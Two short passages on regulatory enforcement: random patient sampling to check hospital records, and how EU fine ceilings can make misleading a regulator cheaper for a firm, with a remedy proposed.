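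The objection is right about inspections that stop at the files, but the inspector could weigh 300 randomly chosen patients, which takes about 15 hours at three minutes each. At the first hospital, about six of the 300 records would be wrong, and the chance that none were wrong would be less than 1%. The inspector has to draw the sample, because a hospital that knew its fine depended on the result might offer its easiest patients.

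Investigators still need documents to examine a past dose, but the EU's ceilings on fines create an incentive to mislead the authority. If a truthful answer would certainly cost the €2 billion firm €60 million, and misleading the authority would add at most €20 million, lying is cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 60 ÷ 80 = 75%. Lying has other risks, including damage to the firm's reputation. A regulator could remove much of the temptation by presuming that a missing log would have shown a breach.
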